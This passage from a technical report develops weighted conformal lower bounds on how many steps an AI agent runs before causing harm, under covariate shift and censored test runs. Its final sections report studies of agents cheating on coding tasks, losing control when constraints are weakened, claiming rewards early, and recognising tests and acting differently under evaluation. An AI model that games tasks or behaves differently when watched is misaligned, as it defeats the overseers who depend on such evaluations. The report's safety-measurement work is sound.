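The precision of the weighted quantile also depends on which cases fail. In the worst case, it depends on K² and on the average weight among the α share of deployment cases with the largest weights. In the subgroup example with α = 5%, that average is 5.2, well below the maximum weight of 21. The maximum weight affects only terms that shrink faster as m grows.

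### Applying these results to censored runs

Pournaderi's theorems cover only covariate shift, with every outcome observed. They also apply to the fixed cutoff because, under the assumptions in the previous section, usable runs differ from deployment only by a covariate shift. We can take the usable runs as the source population and min(T, c) as the outcome. The density ratio is then $P(C \ge c)\,w(x)$, the combined weight multiplied by the share of runs that are usable.

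In the example, the ratio is 0.73 × 60 = 43.8 for long tasks and 0.41 for short ones. This gives K² = 26.4, so the number of effective runs is 730/26.4 ≈ 28, as before. At α = 10%, the limit on any common-threshold method is about one percentage point, five times the limit for 730 equally weighted runs.

The example is also close to the worst case for the weighted quantile. Long tasks make up 60% of deployment, far more than α, so the 10% of deployment with the largest weights consists entirely of long tasks, and its average weight equals the maximum weight.

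This matters if the developer wants the stronger guarantee, that coverage for this particular calibration set is at least 90% with 95% probability. Pournaderi achieves this by running the weighted quantile at a smaller α, and gives an explicit formula for the reduction. If the required reduction is larger than α, the only certified bound is zero. For the developer's 730 usable runs, the formula gives a reduction of 22 percentage points, but α is only 10%. With the same mix of tasks and limits, the developer would need about 3,900 test runs in total to certify anything above zero, whereas about 70 would be enough if they were equally weighted. The formula is somewhat conservative, so a sharper one would lower both numbers.

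### Equal effective sample sizes, unequal precision

*Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) gives the exact large-sample variance of coverage. It compares three shifts with the same K² of 16/7, and therefore the same effective sample size. The outcome is noisier for some covariate values than for others. The first shift puts more weight on the noisy cases, which tend to have high scores, and the second puts more on the less noisy ones. The third depends on a covariate unrelated to the scores. The variances below are for 90% coverage and must be divided by the number of calibration runs.

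| Where the weight falls | Variance × m | Standard deviation of coverage, m = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| High scores | 0.246 | 1.6 points |
| Low scores | 0.114 | 1.1 points |
| Unrelated to scores | 0.206 | 1.4 points |

Kish's formula predicts 0.206 for all three. Simulations with 20,000 calibration sets of 2,000 points each agreed with the theory to within 0.001.

Rewritten for combined weights, Pournaderi's variance is

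$$\frac{1}{n}\Big(\alpha^2\,\mathbb{E}[w(X)] + (1 - 2\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\big[w(X)\,\mathbf{1}\{T < L(X)\}\big]\Big),$$

with averages over deployment and L as the bound whose coverage is exactly 1 − α. The second term grows when the bound fails mostly on heavily weighted tasks. If failures are unrelated to the weights, the whole expression reduces to $\alpha(1 - \alpha)/n_{\text{eff}}$.

For agents, a high score means that harm came early relative to the time the model predicted. A crude model that predicts the same time for every task fails mostly on long tasks, which have the large weights. If harms are spread evenly over the first 50 steps, the formula gives a standard deviation of 7.0 percentage points for the coverage of the developer's 90% bound. The standard deviation would be 5.7 points if the model made a separate prediction for each of the two task types and failed equally often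 on both. For the same reason, the standard error of the 12.8% estimate is 7.6 points, when 28 equally weighted runs would give 6.4. These figures are rough because the formula is for large samples and the developer has only ten long runs.

A better model of harm times can therefore improve precision as well as the bounds themselves, although it can't make up for a lack of long runs.

Estimating the shift weights also changes the variance of coverage, and sometimes lowers it. In one of Pournaderi's simulations with 2,000 calibration points, the variance was 0.146/m with the true weights. With weights from a parametric model fitted to the calibration covariates and a target sample a quarter as large, it rose to 0.260/m. With a target sample 16 times as large as the calibration set, it fell to 0.131/m. Weights fitted to the calibration covariates can correct for chance imbalances in that sample.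 Companies with large usage logs could benefit, but the result holds only in large samples and requires the right form of model for v. Reusing the calibration covariates also loses the exact guarantee that holds for known weights.

Pournaderi derives another improvement from the fact that true density ratios average exactly one in the source population. The method corrects the threshold for the difference between the ratios' sample average and one. In one design, this reduced the theoretical variance at 80% coverage from 0.736/m to 0.589/m, but the corrected threshold also loses the exact guarantee. In the developer's example, the correction would reduce the variance by only about 2%, because most of the uncertainty is about how many of the ten long runs end in harm.

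### When more runs help less than usual

Quadrupling the number of runs normally halves the error. Pournaderi proves that this rate requires K² to be finite. If K² is infinite, the weighted estimate still converges to the right answer, but more slowly. If the probability that a weight exceeds t falls roughly like $t^{-p}$, with p between 1 and 2, and the scores of cases with extreme weights meet a further condition, the error shrinks like $m^{-(1 - 1/p)}$.

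For p = 1.5, the exponent is one third, so halving the error takes eight times as many runs. Pournaderi simulated this case with 250 to 16,000 calibration points and found an exponent of 0.36, much closer to one third than to the usual one half. Ordinary standard errors are invalid here because they rely on the average squared weight, which keeps growing with the sample.

With a few kinds of task and some usable runs of each, all the weights are finite and so is K². The problem can arise with a continuous covariate such as expected length, and the product of two weights can have it when neither factor does. As an illustration, rank tasks by expected length, with u running from 0 for the longest to 1 for the shortest, and suppose testing covers the ranks evenly. Let the shift weight be $v = 0.6\,u^{-0.4}$ and the chance of a long enough limit be $G = u^{0.6}$. Then

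$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{testing}}[v^2] = 1.8, \qquad \mathbb{E}_{\text{testing}}\left[\frac{1}{G}\right] = 2.5, \qquad \mathbb{E}_{\text{testing}}\left[\frac{v^2}{G}\right] = 0.36\int_0^1 u^{-1.4}\,du = \infty.$$

The effective sample size would be 56% of the number of runs, n, with the shift weights alone and 40% with the censoring weights alone. With both, this fraction falls toward zero as n grows. Because p = 1.6, halving the error would take more than six times as many runs.

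A developer may not notice from the data that there are too few effective test runs. The longest tasks are rare in testing and almost never get a long enough time limit, so the observed weights can look moderate until one run has a very large weight and moves the bound.

### Weighting at the time of harm

With the fixed cutoff, every censoring weight depends on the chance that a run's limit is at least 100 steps, but only the first 50 steps determine whether a 50-step bound holds. Weighting each observed harm by 1/G(T | X) takes advantage of this, since more runs reach the time of an early harm than reach the cutoff.

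Suppose half of the long-task runs had a limit of at least 50 steps. Each observed harm before step 50 on a long task then has a combined weight of at most 6/0.5 = 12, instead of 60. The developer can expect to observe at least ten such harms instead of two, and the standard error of the estimated failure rate falls from 7.6 points to 3.6 or less. A fixed cutoff of 50 steps would reduce the error about as much, but it would cap every bound at 50. The improvement comes from leaving out steps 50 to 100, when few runs are still being followed and the weights are large.

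Two-sided intervals can't leave out late survival times. According to *Conformal predictive intervals in survival analysis* (2024), which presents a resampling method for censored data, heavy censoring makes the upper end of the interval especially inaccurate. For a 90% interval, Shin and colleagues need some follow-up as far as the 95th percentile of survival time, while a 90% lower bound needs it only as far as the 10th percentile.

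Late events can also affect the lower end if the method divides by the total weight of the observed events, as Shin and colleagues do. Suppose early events have a total weight of 100 and later ones 900, including 300 from a single event. The estimated share of early events is 10%. If that event had gone unobserved, the estimate would have been 100/700, or 14%. Dividing by the number of runs, or by the sum of the shift weights over all runs, keeps late events out of the estimate.

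Weighting at the time of harm can also avoid some bounds of zero. Shin and colleagues test each candidate time t separately and evaluate the new case's own weight at t. To adapt this to agents, a developer would use the runs with an observed harm before step 100 and the runs that lasted all 100 steps without one. For a long task and a candidate time near the start, almost every run has a limit long enough to reach that time, so the new task's own weight is about 6. Its share of the total weight is 6/1,006, or 0.6%, which is below α = 5% and so doesn't force the bound to zero. The bound would fall at about the third observed harm on a long task, or later, whereas the fixed cutoff of 100 steps gives a bound of zero.

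The theorem of Tibshirani and colleagues covers this procedure when the weights are known. But Yang and Zhao point out that when the weight depends on the outcome, Yin, Shi, Wang and Blei (2024) and Jin, Ren and Candès (2023) use an upper limit for the new case's weight. Here that limit would be the weight at the cutoff, which is again 60, and the bound for a long task at α = 5% would return to zero.

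## Ways to keep the effective sample size up

After testing, a developer can raise the effective sample size by accepting earlier bounds, clipping the largest weights, or leaving some tasks without a bound. Before testing starts, the developer can also choose which runs to follow to full length, which works best in the running example.

### Settling for earlier bounds

With a cutoff of 100 steps, only 10 of the 100 long-task runs are usable. Suppose, as before, that half of the long-task runs and 90% of the short-task runs had a limit of at least 50 steps. With a cutoff of 50, the developer can use 810 short runs with a weight of 0.49 and 50 long runs with a weight of 12. The effective sample size rises from 28 to 135, and the standard error of the estimated failure rate falls from 7.6 points to 3.4. A new long task has 1.2% of the total weight, so it can get a positive bound at α = 5%, which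 it couldn't before.

The drawback is that no bound can be later than 50 steps. This doesn't affect a crude model that makes the same prediction for every task, because its 90% bound is about 39 steps anyway. A better model could have given short tasks a bound between 50 and 100 steps, which the cutoff rules out. The cutoff should therefore be only slightly later than the latest bound the developer expects to use.

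The developer could also drop the censoring weights, count every stop as harm, and calibrate on min(T, C) with the shift weights. This uses all 1,000 runs and gives an effective sample size of 265. The developer doesn't need to know how the limits were set. T and C don't need to be independent either, so the bound remains valid even if a monitor stopped runs because harm looked near. But the bound is much earlier. If stops and harms are spread evenly over the first 50 steps, it falls at about step 11 instead of step 39.

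### Clipping large weights

Clipping replaces every weight above some maximum with that maximum. It is easy and raises the effective sample size quickly, but it changes what the estimate measures. The table shows how clipping affects the developer's 730 usable runs with the original cutoff of 100 steps.

| Largest weight allowed | Total weight removed | Effective sample size | Estimated harm before step 50 | Standard error |
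|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (no clipping) | 0% | 28 | 12.8% | 7.6 points |
| 55 | 5% | 30 | 12.4% | 7.3 points |
| 30 | 30% | 53 | 9.7% | 5.4 points |
| 10 | 50% | 205 | 5.6% | 2.6 points |
| 1 | 59% | 724 | 2.4% | 0.6 points |

The true rate is 12.8% in every row. Clipping at 10 gives long tasks 20% of the total weight, although they make up 60% of deployment. A developer who looked only at the effective sample size of 205 and the small standard error would conclude that a 50-step bound comfortably meets a 10% target. The effective sample size depends only on how equal the weights are, so it can be high even when the weights are wrong.

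Wang and Goel (2026), in *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts*, propose a way to clip weights and still keep a guarantee. They first give an example where unclipped weights fail badly. One kind of case makes up about 10% of the target population but is so rare in the calibration population that a calibration set has only about a 1% chance of including one. If one is included, it has over 90% of the total weight and determines the threshold alone. Because these cases have unusually low scores, coverage then drops to about 10%, against a target of 90%, even though every weight is exactly right.

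Their method has three steps. The first is to learn the density ratio v from two samples of covariates, one from the calibration population and one from the target population. They look for the function w that minimises half the average of w(X)² over the calibration sample, minus the average of w(X) over the target sample. The expected value of this quantity is half the mean squared difference between w and v in the calibration population, plus a constant, so a small value means w is close to v. Wang and Goel search only among functions of the form min(w(x), B), where B is the largest weight allowed. This is more stable than learning an unrestricted ratio and clipping it afterwards. If X takes only a few values, as in the developer's example, the two approaches give the same weights.

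The second step is to estimate how much weight the clipping removed. True density ratios average one over the calibration population, so the bias from clipping is

$$\Delta_B = \mathbb{E}\big[(v(X) - B)^+\big] = 1 - \mathbb{E}\big[\min(v(X), B)\big],$$

where $(\cdot)^+$ means that negative values count as zero. The developer can estimate it by one minus the average learned weight. At B = 1 it equals the total variation distance between the two populations.

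The third step is to run weighted conformal prediction at a higher nominal coverage, $1 - \alpha + \hat\Delta_B + 3\varepsilon$, where ε allows for sampling error in the learned weights. Wang and Goel prove that average coverage is then at least 1 − α if the family of functions they search contains the true ratio. If it does not, coverage can fall short by an amount that cannot be estimated from the data.

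They also prove a guarantee for a given calibration set, with 5ε in place of 3ε. With probability at least 1 − δ, coverage lies between 1 − α and $1 - \alpha + 2\Delta_B + 12\varepsilon$, again if the family contains the true ratio. The required number of calibration cases grows with B² but does not depend on how extreme the true ratio is. The constants are large, so the proof requires about 35 million calibration cases for B = 5, ε = 0.01 and δ = 5%.

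Wang and Goel's experiments better show how their method performs on realistic samples. One used 203,029 photographs from wildlife cameras, with the target photographs taken at different locations from the calibration ones. Over 30 trials with an 80% target, average coverage was well below the target with ordinary split conformal prediction and close to it with both clipped and unclipped weights. Coverage varied least with clipping. When Wang and Goel raised B to 40 or 80, their method's coverage fell well below the target. In simulations with 100 covariates and 600 examples, clipping again made coverage much less variable, and very low values of B slightly lowered average coverage.

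A third experiment, on crime rates in 1,994 US communities, had mixed results. Wang and Goel split the communities at the median share of one racial group, calibrated on those below the median and tested on those above. For two of the four groups, clipping gave stable coverage near the target, while unclipped weights gave erratic coverage. For the split by Black population, strongly clipped weights left coverage far too low. Wang and Goel suggest that their family of ratios did not capture the shift. The design may also have contributed, because a split at the median leaves no overlap in the covariate that defines it, and no finite weight can correct for that.

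B is hard to choose because cross-validation is itself unstable when weights are large. Wang and Goel instead add a penalty proportional to B to the quantity they minimise. In a simulation, one penalty strength worked well for samples of 50 to 500, although the best B changed with the sample size.

### When clipping is worth its price

The method doesn't help the developer. Clipping at 10 removes half of the total weight, so a 90% target would require a nominal coverage of 140%. Any maximum of 50 or less also fails because it requires a nominal coverage of at least 100%. A maximum of 55 requires 95%, even ignoring sampling error, and raises the effective sample size only from 28 to 30. A new long task would then hold 5.5% of the total weight, more than the 5% now allowed, so its bound would be zero. The correction is cautious, since clipping at 10 lowers the estimate by 7.2 points rather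 than 50, but the developer can't know this without knowing the failure rate for long tasks.

Clipping works better if the largest weights belong to a small share of deployment. The combined weights in the previous section were so uneven that the effective sample size, as a fraction of n, shrank toward zero as n grew. Clipping them at 60 would keep that fraction at about 15%. It would also remove 3.9% of the total weight, and losing 3.9 points of nominal coverage is reasonable for that gain in effective sample size.

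Even then, the guarantee holds only on average. The subgroup discussed earlier makes up 0.05% of the calibration population and 1% of the target, and has a weight of about 21. Clipping its weight to 5 lowers the guaranteed average coverage by only 0.8 percentage points. With 300 calibration runs and α = 5%, clipping also gives members of the subgroup a positive bound, where the unclipped method gives zero. But there is an 86% chance that none of the 300 runs comes from the subgroup, in which case the positive bound rests entirely on other kinds of task. If the subgroup consists of requests to delete production data, a bound of zero is better.

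Shin and colleagues, who also clip their estimated weights, leave the effect of extreme shifts on coverage to future work.

### Choosing which runs to follow

Testers set the step limits, so they can choose limits that make the analysis as precise as possible. Davidov and colleagues developed this idea in work on language models.

In their setting, T is the number of responses a model generates to one prompt, up to and including the first that an automatic auditor labels unsafe. They call this time-to-unsafe-sampling. If responses are independent and each is unsafe with probability p, T averages 1/p. For a well-behaved model, p might be one in a million, so nobody will draw enough responses to observe most values of T.

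Before sampling begins, a model fitted on separate prompts predicts quantiles of T for each calibration prompt. From these, the tester works out $k_i$, the largest bound worth considering for prompt i, and caps it at a maximum M. With probability $\pi_i$, the tester then generates up to $k_i$ responses, stopping at the first unsafe one, and otherwise generates none. With a limit between zero and $k_i$, the tester could not check the largest candidate bound, and a higher limit would waste responses. Because the tester chose $\pi_i$, the censoring weight $1/\pi_i$ is known exactly.

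The calibration is a simpler version of Gui and colleagues' varying-cutoff method. Because the weights are exact, the miscoverage estimate divides by the number of prompts instead of the sum of the weights.

Davidov and colleagues then ask which probabilities make this estimate most precise. If the candidate bound fails equally often for every prompt, the variance of the estimate rises in a straight line with the average weight. They therefore solve

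$$\min_{\pi}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \frac{1}{\pi_i} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i=1}^n k_i \pi_i \le \text{budget}, \quad 0 < \pi_i \le 1.$$

The solution is $\pi_i = \min(1,\, 1/\sqrt{\lambda k_i})$, with λ set so that the expected number of responses equals the budget. A prompt that needs 400 responses is followed half as often as one that needs 100. A simpler rule that gives every prompt the same expected number of responses would follow the first prompt a quarter as often as the second, which makes the weights larger.

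They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration data,

$$P(T \ge L(X)) \ge 1 - \alpha - \sqrt{\frac{2\gamma^2 + 5}{n}\,\log\frac{1}{\delta}},$$

where γ is the largest possible weight. The theorem holds for any language model and any quality of prediction, and the responses to one prompt can depend on each other in any way. This last point makes the result relevant to agents, since each step of an agent run depends on the steps before it. To keep γ small, the tester has to cap the bounds. The cap M is γ times the average budget per prompt, so with γ = 2 and 25 responses per prompt, no bound can exceed 50.

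### Experiments on unsafe responses

Davidov and colleagues first simulated 100,000 prompts. For 90% of them, the chance of an unsafe response was between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, and for the other 10% it was between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000. They calibrated on 45,000 prompts with budgets of 10 to 1,200 responses per prompt, and repeated the random sampling 20 times.

The uncalibrated model missed the 90% coverage target. Random limits that ignored the prompt gave coverage far too low for small budgets and too high for large ones. The optimised allocation kept coverage close to 90% at every budget, with the least variation. Allowing larger weights gave later bounds but more variable coverage. With weights of up to 100, the optimised allocation's coverage varied about as much as the equal-spending rule's did with weights of up to 10, and its bounds were much later.

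The next experiment used RealToxicityPrompts, a set of 99,442 sentences. Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model from Meta, completed each sentence from its first half, and the Detoxify classifier labelled each completion as toxic or not. This took about 30 million responses. The uncalibrated model's bounds were too cautious, and limits set without regard to the prompt gave invalid bounds at small budgets. The optimised allocation again had coverage close to 90%, with little variation over five repetitions, and gave later bounds as the budget grew.

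This is the closest existing test of a conformal lower bound on time to harm, and it measures coverage unusually directly. The cap kept the optimised bounds below 2,400, so the researchers could generate exactly as many responses as each bound called for and count the failures. The theorem alone guarantees only about 86% coverage for a 90% target, because its allowance for sampling error is 4.4 points with about 19,900 calibration prompts, γ = 2 and δ = 5%.

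Agent testers will find the scale hard to match. The training prompts alone needed about 25 million responses, 500 per prompt, and completing a sentence with a small model takes far less compute than a 100-step agent run. The harm was also mild and easy to detect automatically. Davidov and colleagues note that they treated the classifier's labels as correct, and that the guarantee may not hold among prompts selected for their low or high bounds.

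The design requires testers to fix the limits before a run starts. If a tester extends a run because it is starting to look dangerous, C depends on T and the weights are no longer valid. Lotan and colleagues adapt the allocation to agent tasks that arrive one at a time, though for time to success rather than time to harm.

Davidov and colleagues assume that calibration prompts and future prompts come from the same distribution. They warn that the mix of prompts can shift even in ordinary use, which could invalidate their bounds.

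### Allocating the budget under a known shift

Their optimisation can be extended to allow for a known shift. The extension below is a new derivation, not a result from their paper.

If run i has shift weight $v_i$ and the tester follows it with probability $\pi_i$, its combined weight is $v_i/\pi_i$. Let $p_i$ be the probability that the candidate bound fails in that run. For a fixed set of tasks, the variance of the estimated failure rate is

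$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^n \left(\frac{v_i^2\, p_i}{\pi_i} - v_i^2\, p_i^2\right).$$

Only the first term depends on $\pi_i$. If we treat $p_i$ as the same for every run, as Davidov and colleagues do, the task is to minimise $\sum_i v_i^2/\pi_i$ within the budget. This also maximises the effective sample size, which is about $n^2 / \sum_i (v_i^2/\pi_i)$. Setting the derivative for each run to zero gives

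$$\pi_i = \min\left(1,\ \frac{v_i}{\sqrt{\lambda k_i}}\right),$$

where $k_i$ is now the cost of following run i to the cutoff. The probability of following a run should be proportional to its shift weight divided by the square root of its cost. If the tester has a rough idea of the risks, multiplying by $\sqrt{p_i}$ improves the allocation further.

In the example, the tester has the budget for 730 full-length runs. Suppose each run uses the same share of that budget. A long task has 13.5 times the shift weight of a short one, so under the rule the tester runs all 100 long tasks to full length first, then 630 of the 900 short ones.

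| | Original limits | Optimised limits |
|---|---|---|
| Short runs followed | 720 | 630 |
| Long runs followed | 10 | 100 |
| Weight of a short run | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Weight of a long run | 60 | 6 |
| Effective sample size | 28 | 259 |
| Standard error | 7.6 points | 2.4 points |

Replacing 90 short runs with 90 long ones makes the effective sample size nine times as large, without introducing bias or requiring an earlier cutoff. The new size is almost as large as the 265 that the developer would get by following all 1,000 runs. Even if each long run cost four times as much as a short one, the original budget would still pay for all 100 long runs and 360 short ones, giving an effective sample size of about 247.

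A tester who can accept a slightly earlier cutoff doesn't need to randomise. The 730 full-length runs take up to 73,000 steps, which is enough to give each of the 1,000 runs a limit of 73 steps. No run then needs a censoring weight, the effective sample size is 265, and bounds can go up to 73 steps.

Once the tester follows every long task to the cutoff, the only way to improve further is to add long tasks to the suite. If the tester could build new tasks freely and use the same budget for 438 long and 292 short ones, the suite would match deployment. All 730 runs would then count equally, and the standard error would be 1.2 points.

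The allocation requires an estimate of v before testing begins, perhaps from the usage logs of an earlier version of the agent. A bad estimate makes the bound less precise but still valid, as long as the developer records the probabilities used and calculates the final weights with a correct v. The tester should follow every kind of task with some minimum probability, because a kind that is rare in today's logs may become common. If no run of that kind reached the cutoff, later weighting can't correct for the missing data.

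### Limiting the claim to tasks with enough test runs

If testing is over and the long runs are missing, the developer can stop claiming a bound for every task. Let A be a set of covariate values where the combined weights are moderate. The developer sets the bound to zero outside A and claims only that

$$P(T \ge L(X) \mid X \in A) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

in deployment. The calibration then uses only runs with covariates in A. Their weights don't change, since restricting deployment to A multiplies all of them by the same constant.

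Excluding a few kinds of task from the bound can greatly increase the effective sample size. Suppose that long tasks in deployment are split evenly between software changes and data migrations, but 9 of the 10 usable long runs are software changes. With weights that restore the deployment mix, the single migration run has 30% of the total weight, and the effective sample size is only 10. Excluding migrations raises it to 48, and the bound still covers 70% of deployment.

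Excluding all long tasks makes the result less useful. The 720 short runs then have equal weights, and the estimated failure rate of a 50-step bound is 2%, with a standard error of 0.5 percentage points. But 60% of deployment has no bound, including the tasks that account for 12 of the 12.8 percentage points of risk. Tasks with large weights are those that testers rarely ran or soon stopped, and for agents these may often be the dangerous tasks.

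Wang and Goel suggest a similar division as future work, in which coverage is nearly exact on one part of the covariate space and the rest is rare in the calibration population. An operator needs the rest to be rare in deployment. Long tasks meet the first condition but not the second, since they make up 1.4% of the usable runs and 60% of the tasks users bring.

The developer has to choose A from the covariates and the weights alone. Dropping a kind of task after seeing that it caused several harms would make the remaining calibration runs look safer than they are. The rule also has to work on a new task before it starts, so that the operator knows whether a bound applies. The following cases should get no bound:

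- kinds of task that appear in the deployment logs but not in the test suite
- kinds of task for which every test run had a limit below the cutoff
- tasks whose own share of the total weight exceeds α
- tasks with a covariate value that the developer has never recorded, such as a newly added tool.

The operator still has to decide how to handle these tasks. A person could review the agent's work from the first step, or the agent could run with irreversible actions blocked.

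Developers should calculate the error rate only over tasks that have a bound. A task without one in effect has a bound of zero, which never fails, so a developer who covers only short tasks could let 25% of the bounds on those tasks fail and still report an error rate of 10% over all of deployment. Developers should also report the share of deployment without a bound, and update that share as the mix of tasks changes.

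## Changes in the harm mechanism, which no weight corrects

Every bound so far assumes that a given kind of task is as dangerous in deployment as in testing. If the same task leads to harm more often or sooner in deployment, the bound can fail too often even with perfect weights and unlimited test runs.

### The effect on coverage

Let $P(T < t \mid x)$ be the probability that a test run with covariates x causes harm before step t, and let $Q(T < t \mid x)$ be the same probability in deployment. A mechanism shift is any difference between the two. With correct weights, calibration controls the deployment average of $P(T < L(X) \mid X)$, whereas the true failure rate is the deployment average of $Q(T < L(X) \mid X)$. A mechanism shift therefore changes the miscoverage by exactly

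$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{deployment}}\big[\,Q(T < L(X) \mid X) - P(T < L(X) \mid X)\,\big].$$

This expression counts only harm before the bound, so a 50-step bound is unaffected if the agent becomes more dangerous only after step 50. Changes in opposite directions can also cancel. If the risk on short tasks rose from 2% to 5% and the risk on long tasks fell from 20% to 18%, the deployment average would still be 12.8%, even though the risk on short tasks had more than doubled.

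The error is easy to calculate if the hazard rises by a constant factor r in deployment. The hazard at a given moment is the rate of harm among runs that have not yet caused any, including those that have already finished safely. If λ(t) is the hazard in testing, the probability of no harm before time t is $S(t) = \exp(-\int_0^t \lambda)$. Multiplying the hazard by r changes this probability to $S(t)^r$. A bound with exactly 90% coverage for every kind of task in testing therefore has coverage of $0.9^r$ in deployment.

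| Deployment hazard relative to testing | Coverage of an exact 90% bound | Harm before step 50 in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 12.8% |
| 2 | 81% | 23.2% |
| 5 | 59% | 44.2% |
| 10 | 35% | 60.9% |

The last column applies the same rule to each kind of task. If the hazard doubles, for example, the risk is $1 - 0.98^2 = 4.0\%$ for short tasks and $1 - 0.8^2 = 36\%$ for long ones. When time is discrete, coverage is very slightly lower than the formula gives.

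Most conformal bounds have 90% coverage only on average over tasks. They lose slightly less coverage for the same $r$, because the average of $S^r$ is at least the $r$-th power of the average of $S$. The developer's correctly weighted bound of 39 steps fails in 10% of deployment cases if the mechanism is unchanged, and in about 18.5% if the hazard doubles.

More testing would not correct this error. With a million test runs, the developer would know the 12.8% figure almost exactly and still be wrong by more than ten percentage points.

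### Two worlds with the same data

No method can detect the shift and adjust the bound using only the data that the methods so far have used, as the following argument shows.

1. The developer has censored test runs, each with its covariates, the smaller of T and C, and a record of which came first. The developer also has the covariates of deployment tasks, but nobody has checked those tasks for harm.
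2. In world A, the harm mechanism is the same in deployment as in testing. World B has the same test runs and the same mix of deployment tasks, but every deployment run causes harm at its first step.
3. The two worlds differ only in when harm occurs in deployment, which the developer has not observed. The data therefore have the same distribution in both.
4. A method turns the data and a new task's covariates into a bound, possibly with some added randomness. Its bound therefore also has the same distribution in both worlds.
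5. In world B, T is always 1, so a bound holds only if it is at most one step. A method that is valid in world B must return such a bound with probability at least 1 − α.
6. By step 4, it must do the same in world A, where nothing has changed.

Harm never occurs before step one, so a lower bound of one step is as uninformative as a bound of zero. If time is measured by the clock instead of in steps, and harm can occur immediately, the bound has to be zero.

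The argument holds as long as the developer's assumptions don't rule out world B, even though world B is absurd as a forecast. It doesn't apply to the methods in the earlier sections, because they assume an unchanged mechanism, which rules out world B. A developer who assumes only that the hazard has at most doubled also rules it out, and can then get a useful bound. Any such assumption has to come from outside the data listed in the first step.

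The closest published result is in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026). They study classifiers that return a set of possible labels and must include the true label often enough for every class. They construct two target populations with the same inputs but different labels. In the first, a certain class occurs only among inputs on which the classifier recognises it easily. In the second, it also occurs among harder inputs, so the threshold for including its label must be looser. A rule that uses no target labels produces the same sets in both populations, so if it is valid in both, its sets are larger than necessary in the first. Han and colleagues stress that the result does not apply under covariate shift, or under any other assumption that links the two populations closely enough.

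*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves a related result about estimating a classifier's accuracy in a new population. Without assumptions about the classifier, the estimate is possible only if the available data and other assumptions determine the distribution of labels given inputs in that population. The paper gives an example in which two assumptions fit the same data but lead to different error rates.

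In the running example, suppose 30% of deployment tasks are long instead of 60%. Under covariate shift, the rates of harm before step 50 stay at 2% for short tasks and 20% for long ones, so the overall rate is 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 20% = 7.4%. But suppose instead that harm comes from malicious users, who tend to bring long tasks, and that these users have become more common. In testing, long tasks made up 53% of the runs with harm before step 50 and 8% of the rest. If those two percentages stay the same in deployment, long tasks can make up 30% of runs only if 49% of runs cause harm before step 50. Both 7.4% and 49% fit the test runs and the deployment covariates equally well.

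*Doubly Robust Calibration of Prediction Sets under Covariate Shift* (2022) proves that, even if the mechanism is unchanged, no method can give a useful coverage guarantee in a finite sample when both the covariate shift and the distribution of outcomes given the covariates are unknown. That problem shrinks as the sample grows and the estimated weights improve, but worlds A and B remain indistinguishable however much data the developer collects.

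### Why the type of shift depends on the records

Whether a change counts as a covariate shift or a mechanism shift depends partly on what testers record and vary. In the earlier example, permission to delete files raises the risk of harm before step 50 on long tasks from 10% to 30%. In deployment, the agent has this permission on 90% of long tasks, so the true failure rate of a 50-step bound is 17.6%.

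| What testers do | Type of shift | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Grant the permission in some runs and record it | Covariate shift | The weighted estimate is 17.6%, which is correct |
| Record permissions but never grant this one | Overlap failure | The bound is zero for 54% of deployment tasks |
| Neither grant nor record it | Mechanism shift | The weighted estimate is 6.8%, and a 50-step bound appears safe |

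When overlap fails, the developer can see from the deployment logs that no test run resembles most long tasks. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves, with a two-problem argument like the one above, that the developer cannot determine how dangerous those tasks are from the test runs alone. But the developer at least knows which tasks have no valid bound. Recording a setting is therefore worthwhile even if no test varies it, because without the record the developer could use a wrong bound without knowing it.

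Varying many settings takes many runs. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* tested eight models under all 64 combinations of four settings, which were whether agents could see their peers' actions, two features of an assigned persona, and a rule about deliberation. The study used 84,540 runs to estimate how each setting changed the hazard, at each step, of claiming a reward early rather than of causing harm. Its researchers say that the controlled setting does not stand in for full deployment. Ten yes-or-no settings would give 1,024 combinations, which is more than the developer's number of test runs.

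Varying one setting at a time takes fewer runs but can miss interactions between settings. Bouke cites a study that varied whether an agent's constraints had been weakened and whether it had an opportunity for an unsafe action. Loss of control occurred in 55% of runs with both conditions and in at most 9.33% of runs with any other combination, so testing each factor alone would have missed most of the risk.

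It is also hard to guess which settings to record. In another study that Bouke cites, the option to flag a task for a human reduced GPT-5's rate of cheating on contradictory coding tasks from 54% to 9%. Cheating on a coding task is not necessarily harm, but if harm before the bound followed the same pattern, with the option available in testing and missing in deployment, the hazard would be about eight times higher in deployment and an exact 90% bound would have about 42% coverage.

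### Agents that recognise a test

The fact that the agent is being tested is one difference from deployment that a tester cannot easily vary, and agents often notice it. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, an Anthropic model, considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This does not prove that the model behaved differently. If an agent suspects a test but acts as it would in deployment, the harm mechanism is the same in both settings.

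*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a critique of Anthropic's reporting on the same model, focuses on another measure that is closer to behaviour. In 43% of audit transcripts, a judge connected internal signs of test awareness to a concrete choice by the model, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. The critique's main complaint is that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how large these effects were, or of whether they made the model look safer or more dangerous. A developer needs both estimates to correct a bound.

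Studies that do measure the direction disagree. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared how agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in evaluations and in comparable real use. All six models did worse in the evaluations, so a bound calibrated on such tests would probably be too cautious. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured changed its success rate substantially. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the objective had opposite effects.

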